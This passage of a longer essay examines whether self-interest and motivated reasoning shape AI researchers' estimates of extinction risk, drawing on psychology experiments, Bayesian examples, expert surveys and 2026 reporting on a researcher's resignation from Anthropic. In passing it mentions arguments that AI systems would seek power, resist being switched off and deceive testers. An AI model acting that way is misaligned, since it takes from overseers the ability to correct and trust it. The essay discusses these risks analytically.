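The other is that the danger didn't feel real to him. He compares himself to teenagers who don't wear seat belts. They would agree that a crash could kill them, but they don't quite believe it. He suspected that other AGI researchers could easily imagine a rival beating them or their company running out of money, but not their own mistake killing everyone.

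Only the first explanation describes motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. The second is closer to a failure of imagination. A vivid description of the danger might change the mind of someone who had never pictured it, but someone protecting their status might just look for a better reply.

Yudkowsky was describing his own thoughts from six or more years earlier, and the story supports the plan he had since adopted. His account is still useful evidence, because people rarely admit to motivated reasoning. He was less sure about other people, and before guessing he warned that it is "unsafe to say what other people are thinking".

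### How people come to believe what they want

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether wishes affect beliefs at all. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed the experiments and argued that wishes do affect beliefs, but within limits. People try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it.

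The bias comes in while people are looking for support for the conclusion they want. For example, a student who hopes to do well at university may remember more of her past successes than of her failures, and may work out a theory about why someone with her personality is likely to succeed. Her memories may be accurate and her theory sensible, but she doesn't notice that she also knows things that support the opposite conclusion, and that she would have remembered those if she had wanted to reach it. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a term borrowed from other psychologists.

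Motivated reasoning should therefore be easiest where the evidence is weak and many assumptions are defensible, as in the case for building AGI. For example, Bostrom's highest acceptable risk falls by more than half if people discount future years slightly, and it is reasonable either to discount them or not to. A developer who wants to go ahead can pick assumptions that lead to that answer without making any mistake in the arithmetic, and so can a critic who wants him to stop.

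Expertise may not protect much against motivated reasoning. Kahan points out in *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that wishes can affect slow, careful analysis as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether it supports the exciting result they hope for. People who are good at constructing arguments can also argue for more conclusions.

Wanting to be accurate does help in many cases. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. But in some of these experiments, the expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the information. Telling them afterwards had no effect, even if they hadn't yet given their answers. If the same is true of AI researchers, asking them to justify their work will do little good after they have spent ten years reading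 the evidence as enthusiasts.

### Experiments on self-interest

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, asked 98 business students to settle a lawsuit in pairs. One student in each pair, chosen at random, played a plaintiff suing for $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car, and the other played the defendant. Both received the same 27 pages of evidence. A judge had read the same pages and set the award the plaintiff would receive if the pair couldn't agree within half an hour. Each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement. The money was imaginary, but the results counted towards the students' grades.

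The students guessed the judge's award before they negotiated, and the experimenters rewarded accurate guesses. The plaintiffs still guessed about $22,000 more than the defendants on average, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle.

Other pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap between their guesses fell to less than $5,000, and only 4% failed to settle. The researchers had found in earlier work that just telling people about the bias made no difference. Those people expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

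Babcock and colleagues also describe an older experiment on fair pay. Participants learned that one person had worked seven hours for $25, and had to say what someone who had worked ten hours should get. When they had worked the ten hours themselves, they said $35.24 on average, almost exactly the same hourly rate. When the other person had, they said $30.29, about halfway between equal hourly pay and equal total pay. Both principles are reasonable, so participants could favor themselves without defending an absurd one.

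Experience doesn't seem to remove this bias. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) concluded that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively, and they found signs of it in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. In their study of 468 American law students, Stark and Milyavsky cite earlier findings that lawyers and law students tend to make self-serving judgements of fairness when they represent a client.

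People can also protect a comfortable belief by not finding out whether it is true. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested this with a choice between two ways of paying yourself and a stranger:

| Option | You get | The stranger gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 |
| B | $5 | $5 |

When people could see all the payments, 74% chose the fair option, B. In another version, a coin toss decided whether the stranger's payments were swapped. If they were, A was better for both people. The person choosing could click a button to find out for free, but about half didn't. When the payments hadn't been swapped, only 37% of choosers picked B. Those who clicked were about as fair as people in the first version, but everyone who didn't click took the $6.

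Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether some people had just not bothered to click. They made looking and not looking equally easy by having people open one of two folders. Fair choices still fell from 78% to 22%, though only 27 people made choices. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined many such experiments, with 6,531 participants in total. They found that 40% avoided the information and that having the option to avoid it reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points.

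Someone who doesn't look knows only that A pays them a dollar more, so they will probably choose A whether they are greedy or just not paying attention. The 40% figure therefore doesn't show how many people were looking for an excuse to be selfish. Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tried to separate these motives. When people divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5% chose not to see what the charity would get. When they divided money between two charities and had nothing to gain, 20.4% still chose not to look. The difference wasn't significant.

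Some people did seem to want an excuse. About 17% were generous to the charity when they could see everything and selfish when they could choose not to look, while only 3% did the reverse. But we can't tell who wanted an excuse just from who didn't look. Similarly, a company that releases an AI system without testing it for some danger may be avoiding bad news, but it may also be short of staff or think the test is useless.

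The classic experiment on unwelcome evidence is *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting executions deter murder and one suggesting they don't. One study compared murder rates before and after states changed their laws, and the other compared neighbouring states. The experimenters varied which method went with which result, but students on each side tended to think the study they agreed with was the better one.

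### Denial in groups

These experiments mostly concern people making judgements alone, but AI researchers work in teams. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou modelled how denial can spread through a group even without pressure to conform.

People in his model care about how they feel while they wait for the future, so bad news hurts before anything bad happens. They can face the news and act on it, or ignore it and carry on hopefully. Which choice is better for them depends partly on what everyone else does.

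As a simplified example, suppose ten people work on a project and learn that it is probably heading for disaster. Anyone who accepts the news gains 3 points because she can stop wasting effort, but she loses half a point to dread for each colleague who carries on and makes the disaster worse. If all nine colleagues accept the news, she has nothing to dread, so she accepts it too. If all nine ignore it, she would lose 4.5 points by accepting it and gain only 3, so she ignores it as well. The same group with the same evidence could therefore settle into either realism or denial.

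Bénabou found that denial spreads in this way when it makes other people worse off. If a colleague's stubborn optimism helps everyone, for instance because she works harder on a project that can still succeed, the truth becomes easier for others to face, which limits the spread of denial. He also found that realism and denial tend to spread from leaders to the people below them, because leaders' mistakes affect others the most.

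If AGI is as dangerous as pessimists think, it fits the harmful case. A researcher who expects other companies to build AGI anyway would gain little by admitting the danger to herself, since her resignation would hardly reduce it and she would have to live with the dread. But Bénabou's model explains only how a group that denies the danger could arise. People who work on AGI because they have good reasons to think it will go well would look much the same from outside.

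### Why honest people can look biased

The main objection to research on motivated reasoning in the 1970s was that people's existing beliefs could explain the results just as well. Someone may reach a self-serving conclusion because it seems more plausible given what they already believe. Kunda notes that some psychologists thought the dispute could never be settled, because supporters of either explanation could account for the results of any experiment.

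The objection is a good one. Suppose a study concludes that a certain method will make AGI safe, and everyone agrees that such studies are right 80% of the time, whether or not the method works. After reading it, an optimist who was 90% sure that the method works should think there is about a 3% chance that the study is wrong. A pessimist who gave the method a 10% chance of working should put that figure at about 69%. The pessimist therefore has good reason to search the study for mistakes, even though she may badly want it to be right.

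Prior beliefs could explain some of the death penalty results in the same way. But in this simple example, reading one study on each side should leave both people where they started, because the studies cancel out. The students instead said they had become more convinced of their original views. Even this could happen without wishful thinking if people also disagree about which kinds of study to trust, but that explanation requires more assumptions.

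The lawsuit experiment avoids the problem because the researchers assigned the roles at random. The plaintiffs were no more likely than the defendants to sympathise with motorcyclists beforehand, so the difference between the two sides' guesses must have come from the roles.

People who think AGI will probably go well are more likely to take jobs building it, and people who think it will kill everyone are more likely to stay away. Developers would therefore be more optimistic than outsiders even if nobody deceived themselves, which makes surveys of AI researchers hard to interpret. Developers may also know more about the systems they build. Similarly, people who worry most about AI are more likely to join organisations that campaign against it, and may know more about the arguments for worrying.

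### What continued work proves

If a researcher says nobody can make AGI safe and keeps working on it, how strongly does this suggest that her interests are driving her view? The numbers below are only illustrative, but they make the reasoning easier to check.

Suppose that self-interest drives the views of 30% of the researchers who say this, and that 90% of those researchers keep working on AGI. Suppose also that 60% of the rest keep working on it because they think the risk is small, that rivals would do worse, or that the benefits are worth it. Out of 1,000 researchers, 270 would continue out of self-interest and 420 for other reasons. Learning that a researcher continues would therefore raise the chance that self-interest drives her view from 30% to only about 39% (270/690).

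How suspicious we should be of a researcher who keeps working on AGI depends mostly on what she believes. An unbiased person has good reason to continue if she thinks AGI can't be guaranteed safe but probably won't hurt anyone. It would be much stranger for her to continue if she thought that AGI would soon kill everyone and that stopping would delay it.

| What the researcher believes | Chance that she would continue if unbiased | Chance that self-interest drives her view, if she continues |
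|---|---|---|
| There is no guarantee, but the risk is tiny | 90% | 30% |
| The risk is substantial, but careful builders reduce it | 60% | 39% |
| Safe AGI won't come in time, but rivals will build it anyway | 30% | 56% |
| Any AGI will soon kill everyone, and stopping would delay it | 10% | 79% |

A critic has to find out which kind of impossibility a researcher believes in before treating her job as evidence of motivated reasoning. Wang belongs near the top of the table.

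The result also depends on the starting estimate. With the original 90% and 60%, a critic who starts with a 60% chance of self-interest ends at 69%, while a friend who starts at 10% ends at 14%. The same evidence has widened the gap between them from 50 to about 55 percentage points. Kahan warns that people may see motivated reasoning only in those who disagree with them, and someone who does this will start with a high estimate for every opponent.

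The researcher would give stronger evidence of self-interest if she changed her justification every time someone answered it. She might say first that AGI is a long way off, then that her company will make it safe, then that a worse company would build it otherwise. Suppose that 50% of people whose interests drive their view behave like this, but only 10% of other people do. This behaviour alone would raise the chance that her interests drive her view from the initial 30% to about 68%. Her continued work on AGI would raise it further, to about 76%, if the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether her interests drive her view.

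But these figures depend on the assumption that honest people rarely change their justifications, and that assumption may be wrong. Many people have several reasons for what they do and mention only the one that seems easiest to explain. If 30% of unbiased people would also change their justification under questioning, the 68% falls to about 42%.

### Why a bad motive doesn't refute an argument

Suppose we somehow learned that a researcher believes in building AGI only because she wants to be famous. Her argument could still be correct. An umbrella seller wants it to rain, but that doesn't make the forecast he shows you less accurate. Rejecting an argument because of the arguer's motives is called the motive fallacy, a kind of ad hominem argument.

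Pointing to motives can't settle a dispute when both sides have them, as Wang and the Singularity Institute did. Yudkowsky thought AGI researchers kept writing code partly for status. A commenter on his essay replied that Yudkowsky's own position was convenient, because someone who produces nothing others can test doesn't have to fail in public.

Motives matter more when we have to take someone's word for something. Anyone can check the inequality for joining an AGI race, no matter who wrote it. But outsiders may lack the information to check a company's estimate of how likely humanity is to survive its AGI. In that case, they have good reason to ask what the company gains from being believed.

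Motives also affect which arguments we hear. A company with a stake in AGI may present five good arguments for building it and never look for the five good arguments against. The five it presents still deserve answers on their merits, but its silence about the others doesn't show that they don't exist.

### Some useful tests

The best test is to ask people in advance what would make them stop, because once the evidence is in, they can choose a condition it doesn't meet. A researcher might say she would stop if an AI system deceived its testers. If one later does, we can see whether she keeps her word. If she never names a condition, as Wang never did, we can't tell whether any evidence would have changed her mind.

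It must also be possible to meet the condition. Yudkowsky decided that he should have told himself not to proceed until he knew positively that the ground was safe. That rule would have protected him from his early plans, but it amounts to a permanent ban if nobody can ever guarantee that AGI is safe. People who want AGI research to stop should likewise be willing to say what evidence would persuade them to let it continue, though someone who believes friendly AI is strictly impossible may honestly answer that nothing would.

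Another test is whether someone examines both sides equally hard. A developer may demand a rigorous proof that AI is dangerous but accept a rough guess about how many diseases it will cure. Critics may do the same if they demand a proof that AI is safe but accept a rough guess about how likely it is to kill everyone. Prior beliefs can justify some extra scrutiny, so the fairest comparison is between the standards of evidence someone applies to each side. For example, someone who rejects a small survey as evidence that a company's safety methods fail should also reject a similar survey as evidence that they work.

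People can also run this test on themselves. Kunda notes that in a follow-up to the death penalty experiment, asking people to be accurate did not remove the bias, but Babcock and colleagues report that telling them to "consider the opposite" did. A researcher who has just read a reassuring safety report could ask whether she would have trusted the same methods if they had produced an alarming result. Like the students in the lawsuit experiment, she could also write down the weaknesses of her own case, which probably works better than promising to be objective.

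Whether someone's reasons are stable is harder to judge, because a person who never changes her reasons may simply be stubborn. The test is how she reacts when one of them turns out to be false. If she says she works on AGI mainly because her company is more careful than its rivals, and then learns that it isn't, she should become less sure that she is doing the right thing. She may still have other reasons to continue, but if she is exactly as confident as before, the reason she gave can't have contributed much to her confidence.

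Finally, people may make sacrifices. Jacob Coxon, for example, gave up equity when he resigned from Anthropic. Suppose that 10% of people whose interests drive their view would make such a sacrifice, compared with 30% of other people. If we started with a 30% chance that someone's interests drive their view, learning that they made the sacrifice would lower it to about 13%.

A sacrifice shows that someone is sincere, but sincere people are often wrong. The lack of a sacrifice is weak evidence of bias, because a researcher who honestly thinks her work is good for the world has no reason to give it up. It can also be hard to tell how much someone is giving up. Someone who leaves a company may gain admirers elsewhere, and a billionaire who runs an AI company without a salary gives up almost nothing if he really wants to be the person who built AGI.

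## Do AI developers' beliefs about the risk follow their interests?

Babcock and colleagues assigned their students' roles at random, but people choose to work at OpenAI. If developers worry less about AI than outsiders do, their interests may have shaped their beliefs, or people who were already less worried may have been more likely to take the job.

### What a fair test would need

A good way to test this would be to ask a large group of researchers for their p(doom), wait for some of them to change jobs, and ask again. Suppose 200 researchers put the risk at 20% on average. A hundred of them join frontier developers, and two years later their average has fallen to 12%, while the average of the hundred who stayed in universities has fallen to 18%. News that reached everyone could explain a fall of two points, but the other six points would have something to do with the new jobs.

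Those six points still wouldn't have to come from self-interest. Someone who joins a company sees its unpublished work and spends time with its staff, and either could honestly change her mind. It would help to compare people who do the same work but have different amounts at stake, such as two engineers on one team who hold very different numbers of shares. If the company's value doubles, both get the same news, but the one with more shares gains a much stronger financial motive to believe the risk is small.

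| Why developers might worry less | Before they take the job | In their first years there | When their shares double in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | As worried as other researchers | Worry falls | Worry falls further, most of all for large shareholders |
| Selection | Already less worried | No change | No change |
| Ignorance of the arguments | Less worried if they haven't met them | Worry may rise if colleagues explain them | No change |
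| Professional culture | Similar to their old colleagues | They move towards their new colleagues' view, whatever it is | No change |

None of the surveys below includes either test. Each was either done once or repeated with a new sample, so the results can show that groups differ but not why.

### Industry and academia

Field asked the 111 experts in his survey what they were working on and how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At most 18 of them worked in industry and 10 in safety research, and most of the rest were academics. These are the average answers to five of the statements:

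| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
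| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were a little more relaxed than academics on the first two statements, as a cynic would expect. But they were a little less relaxed on the other three, and they were the group least inclined to call safety work a waste of time, even though their employers would bear the cost of any delay. All these gaps are small. With so few people from industry, a gap of 0.3 on the first statement would turn up by chance at least one time in three if the two groups held the same views.

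People in industry were also more likely than academics to want developers to build more powerful systems as fast as possible (36% compared with 23%). But that 36% is about half a dozen people, and "industry" here covers anyone who does AI work for a company. Few of them are likely to own part of a frontier developer.

In a much larger survey, researchers at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. According to Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, about 3% named a threat to human existence, and the share was about the same in industry as in academia. Another 4% named the alignment or control of AI. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation all came up more often.

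The question asked only for each person's main worry, so it is a limited test of whether commercial interests make people play down extinction. If they did, one might expect fewer people in industry to mention it, but someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone may still worry most about fake videos, which are already here.

### Half of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It collected answers for its latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Like earlier rounds, this one asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The 2024 figures come from a report in the Hungarian press,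 Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, and from a later paper that used the same question.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the survey | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median probability of extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
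| Would feel most hopeful if AI progress sped up | 39% | 34% |
| Would feel most hopeful if it slowed down | 35% | 34% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 70% | 72% |

When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in the 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI ends in catastrophe, and 26% gave at least 25%. Nearly all these researchers owe their careers to AI. If self-interest strongly influenced their beliefs, it would be odd for half of them to think catastrophe this likely.

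Financial interest alone also doesn't easily explain how researchers' estimates changed over time. In the two years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the value of the chip maker Nvidia rose eightfold and AI skills became far more valuable. AI researchers had more to lose from bad news about AI in 2024 than in 2023, yet their median estimate of the risk doubled. Perhaps rapid progress gave them enough evidence of danger to outweigh their growing interest in ignoring it. Or perhaps the second survey attracted a more worried group, since only about 10% of those invited replied.

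However, respondents could give a high number in the survey without having to resign or even tell their employers. A test of self-interest would be more revealing if the belief had consequences, for instance if anyone who put the risk above 10% had to support a pause. Researchers split almost evenly on the survey's closest question to this, which was about the best pace of progress.

The survey also provides little evidence about the people critics usually have in mind. The researchers who ran it think it under-represents staff of frontier developers, because those companies now publish less at the conferences used to find respondents.

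### Who joins and who replies

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, since people who expect AI to achieve little don't usually spend their careers on it. This may be why leaders of frontier companies predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports, the median member of a large panel of experts expects much slower progress. Fast forecasts help a company raise money, but someone who believed in slow progress would also have been unlikely to found a frontier company.

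Selection can make a company's staff more or less worried about extinction than other researchers without changing anyone's mind. Suppose half of 1,000 researchers are worried. If a company puts off worried people, it might recruit 5% of them and 15% of the others, so only a quarter of its new staff would be worried. If it attracts people who want to make AI safer, it might recruit 15% of the worried and 5% of the others, so three-quarters would be worried.

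The same arithmetic applies to surveys. If worried researchers are three times as likely to reply, a survey of an evenly divided field will find three worried people for every unworried one. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) thought researchers who don't care about the risk might not have opened the invitation. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey leaned towards an alarmist view.

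AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four differently worded questions gave similar answers in 2023, with medians of 5% or 10%. That is a good answer to someone who blames the wording, but it doesn't show what the majority who didn't respond think, because they answered none of the four questions. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but nobody can compare the response rates of worried and unworried people without knowing what the non-respondents think.

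Answers from an audience at Harvard show how strong selection can be. Before a public event on the dangers of AI, attendees answered a close variant of AI Impacts' question. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The wording and date also differed slightly, but most people who attend an event about extinction probably have some reason to think it likely.

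Safety researchers select themselves in much the same way. Most of those in Field's sample came from a fellowship on AI risk, so their average score of 1.57 on whether people overstate the danger probably reflects who applies more than any effect of safety work on their opinions.

### Ignorance and professional culture

David Krueger, an AI researcher who now runs a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, has a different explanation for why many of his colleagues dismiss the danger. When he entered the field, he knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist being switched off, but assumed that experienced researchers had good reasons not to worry. He wrote in *Facing ai extinction* that after ten years he had concluded that the main reasons for their lack of concern were "cultural and historical".

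AI had been through several rounds of excitement and disappointment. By 2012, Krueger says, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they matched human intelligence, and had turned to narrower problems such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers assumed they were ignorant and had read too much science fiction. In his experience, the researchers themselves often didn't know the arguments. They were also used to settling disputes by experiment, and no safe experiment can show whether an AI would kill everyone.

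Answers to the 2023 survey fit this account quite well. When asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% of researchers answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". But a majority also thought there was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Many researchers apparently thought that worried outsiders were confused, even though their own estimates were worrying.

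Field tested the claim about ignorance more directly by asking experts about specific concepts. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources. He also asked about scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew this concept at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

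Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so worry could just as easily lead to knowledge. The link is also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

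If ignorance were the main cause, reading a good argument should make people more concerned. Field gave each person one of four texts, chosen at random. Three warned about the dangers of technology, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. The average opinion moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the choice of text made little difference. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and a few minutes of reading may be too little to change a professional's mind. Still, this was the only part of the survey that randomly assigned what people learned, and it gives the ignorance theory little support.

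Self-interest can also keep people ignorant. An engineer who suspects that the safety literature would make her job harder to enjoy has a reason not to read it, like the participants in Dana and colleagues' experiment who chose not to learn the facts. Most engineers are also busy, which could also explain why they haven't read it.

Culture can also make people more worried. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, compared the two companies in posts quoted in the International Business Times article *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood them well. Staff at both companies stand to gain enormously if their employer succeeds. If Coxon is right, people with similar financial interests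 hold quite different beliefs, and something else must explain the difference, such as whom each company hires or what staff hear from their colleagues. But this is one man's impression, and he had just quit in protest.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Many critics think the companies' interests instead lead developers to exaggerate the danger. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, lists possible motives in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. A technology that could destroy the world sounds like a good investment. Warnings attract attention and let a company present its own product as the safe one. They can also persuade governments to regulate competitors, including those that release their models for anyone to download. Some people might also hope to sell help complying with the new rules.

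Ng describes how someone could drift into alarmism without planning it. A researcher makes a mild remark about the dangers of AI and gets praise for it, so she makes a stronger one. Eventually she feels bound to stay consistent with her public statements. This account is plausible, but it applies equally well to a researcher who gets laughs by mocking people who fear extinction. Ng admits that it is hard to guess a particular person's motives, and says he prefers to argue about policies. He also discloses that he strongly supports open source, which he thinks the warnings threaten.

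The usual reply is that the worries are older than the companies. In testimony to Canada's parliament, available at openparliament.ca, Krueger called the idea that extinction risk is a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because people in the field were discussing it decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Yudkowsky and Legg, for example, were arguing about it in 2008. This shows that marketing departments didn't invent the idea, but companies can still use it. Krueger acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

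Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, written in late 2024, tries a better test. If talk of extinction is good for business, the heads of other large technology companies should talk about it too. Except for Elon Musk, they didn't. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos of Amazon said it was overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Zuckerberg evidently didn't think the warnings were good for business. According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to stop warning people about AI, partly because he feared what lawmakers would think.

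The article also follows Sam Altman's statements over the years. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023, when OpenAI was already famous, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct and expected "the best world ever". In September 2024 he published an essay that didn't mention extinction. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wrote more about the benefits of AI as his company grew.

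Of the evidence here, this comes closest to comparing what founders say before and after their stake changes, and it suggests that success makes them sound less worried. But it covers only two people, and what they say in public may differ from what they believe. Altman may also have found ChatGPT's behaviour reassuring. The pattern also didn't last. In September 2026, when both companies were worth far more, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development and Altman agreed.

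In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express more fear in private. An employee of a leading company told Obsolete much the same about the company's founders. If the warnings were mainly marketing, executives should sound calmer in private than in public, but neither claim is easy to check. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind advised viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. She was speaking in a series of interviews with current and former employees of AI companies. Palisade Research, the non-profit that organised the series, admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented.

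The claim about regulation is harder to dismiss, because a company can want strict rules for its rivals and loose ones for itself. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have set binding safety rules for the most powerful models. Their opposition suggests that they didn't want regulation in general, but it doesn't show that they would oppose a law that mostly hurt others.

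### Doubt as a political tool

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, looked at how companies could instead use doubt about the risk in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). The tobacco industry spent decades casting doubt on the evidence that smoking causes cancer, and Baum thought AI companies could try to avoid regulation by doing the same with the evidence that superintelligence is dangerous. They would only have to make the question look too unsettled for lawmakers to act on, not prove that superintelligence is safe.

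Baum didn't accuse sceptics in general of doing this, and thought that most scepticism at the time was honest. One weakness of his comparison is that scientists already had strong evidence from smokers' deaths when tobacco companies were paying for doubt, whereas nobody has data on superintelligence. Someone who says the danger is unproven may be describing the evidence correctly. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now at the AI Now Institute, complains in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people who predict extinction make claims that can't be disproved. She no longer works for a frontier developer, so it is hard to see her doubts as a defence of its profits.

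People who warn about AI for a living have interests too. A safety researcher's grants, a campaigner's donations and an author's book sales all depend partly on the public believing the danger is serious. Many safety researchers could earn more by making AI more capable, which may bias them towards lower estimates of the risk, but status and a sense of purpose probably bias them towards higher ones.

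A forecasting project in 2022 asked several kinds of people for the chance that AI will make humanity extinct by 2100. Grace and colleagues report these medians:

| Group | Number of people | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in existential risk | 15 | 4.75% |
| AI experts | 59 experts in these two groups combined | 3% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | | 2% |
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) | 88 | 0.38% |

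The group whose work depends most on the danger gave the highest estimate. Self-interest could explain this, but so could selection, because people who thought extinction was very unlikely would have chosen another subject. Knowledge could also explain it, if specialists have heard arguments that superforecasters haven't. The difference between the risk specialists and the AI experts could easily be due to chance, since there were only 15 risk specialists.

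Almost any opinion about AI risk would suit somebody's interests. If an executive says the risk is 20%, a critic can call it marketing, and if he says it is 1%, the same critic can accuse him of protecting sales. The critic can also say that a safety researcher who answers 20% wants grants, and that one who answers 1% wants a job at OpenAI. A critic who is equally ready to make either accusation learns nothing about a person's motives from their answer. A theory about motives explains something only if it predicts which people will say what, and the prediction could turn out to be wrong.

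A reader of the Obsolete article proposed that companies selling access to closed models gain if people think powerful open models are dangerous, while companies that rely on open source gain if people think the opposite. This theory predicts that OpenAI will sound worried and Meta will sound relaxed, which was roughly true for years. But it doesn't explain why Altman became more cheerful in 2023, when OpenAI was selling access to closed models and, on this theory, still stood to gain from frightening people.

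## Why do people who think AI could kill everyone stay at AI companies?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of data, mostly at OpenAI and for the last few months at Anthropic. Explaining his resignation on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build a superintelligence that could improve itself, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

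In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he expected competition to make companies cut corners. He had moved there because of its reputation for safety and still thought its efforts were sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But he had concluded that no company could build AGI responsibly unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down together.

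Anthropic's employees get their first shares after six months. Coxon left after four, so he got none, though he kept his shares in OpenAI.

Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public posts, which Axios collected in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right, put the risk of extinction above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but wasn't clearly on track to have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads one of Anthropic's oversight teams, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could come within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

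Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). Coxon resigned from another company over the same worry. A day later, Paul Christiano, who shares that worry and used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, joined OpenAI's board and safety committee. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes his warning that people would "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die.

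None of these people claimed that safe AGI is impossible. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan "yet", and Christiano was warning about a superintelligence built without better alignment. Their statements fit the substantial-risk claim or the not-in-time claim, which leaves the question of why they help to build something that nobody yet knows how to make safe. In one way, their work is harder to defend than working on AGI while believing that safety is impossible, because if the problem can be solved, a delay could give people time to solve it.

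### How people reacted

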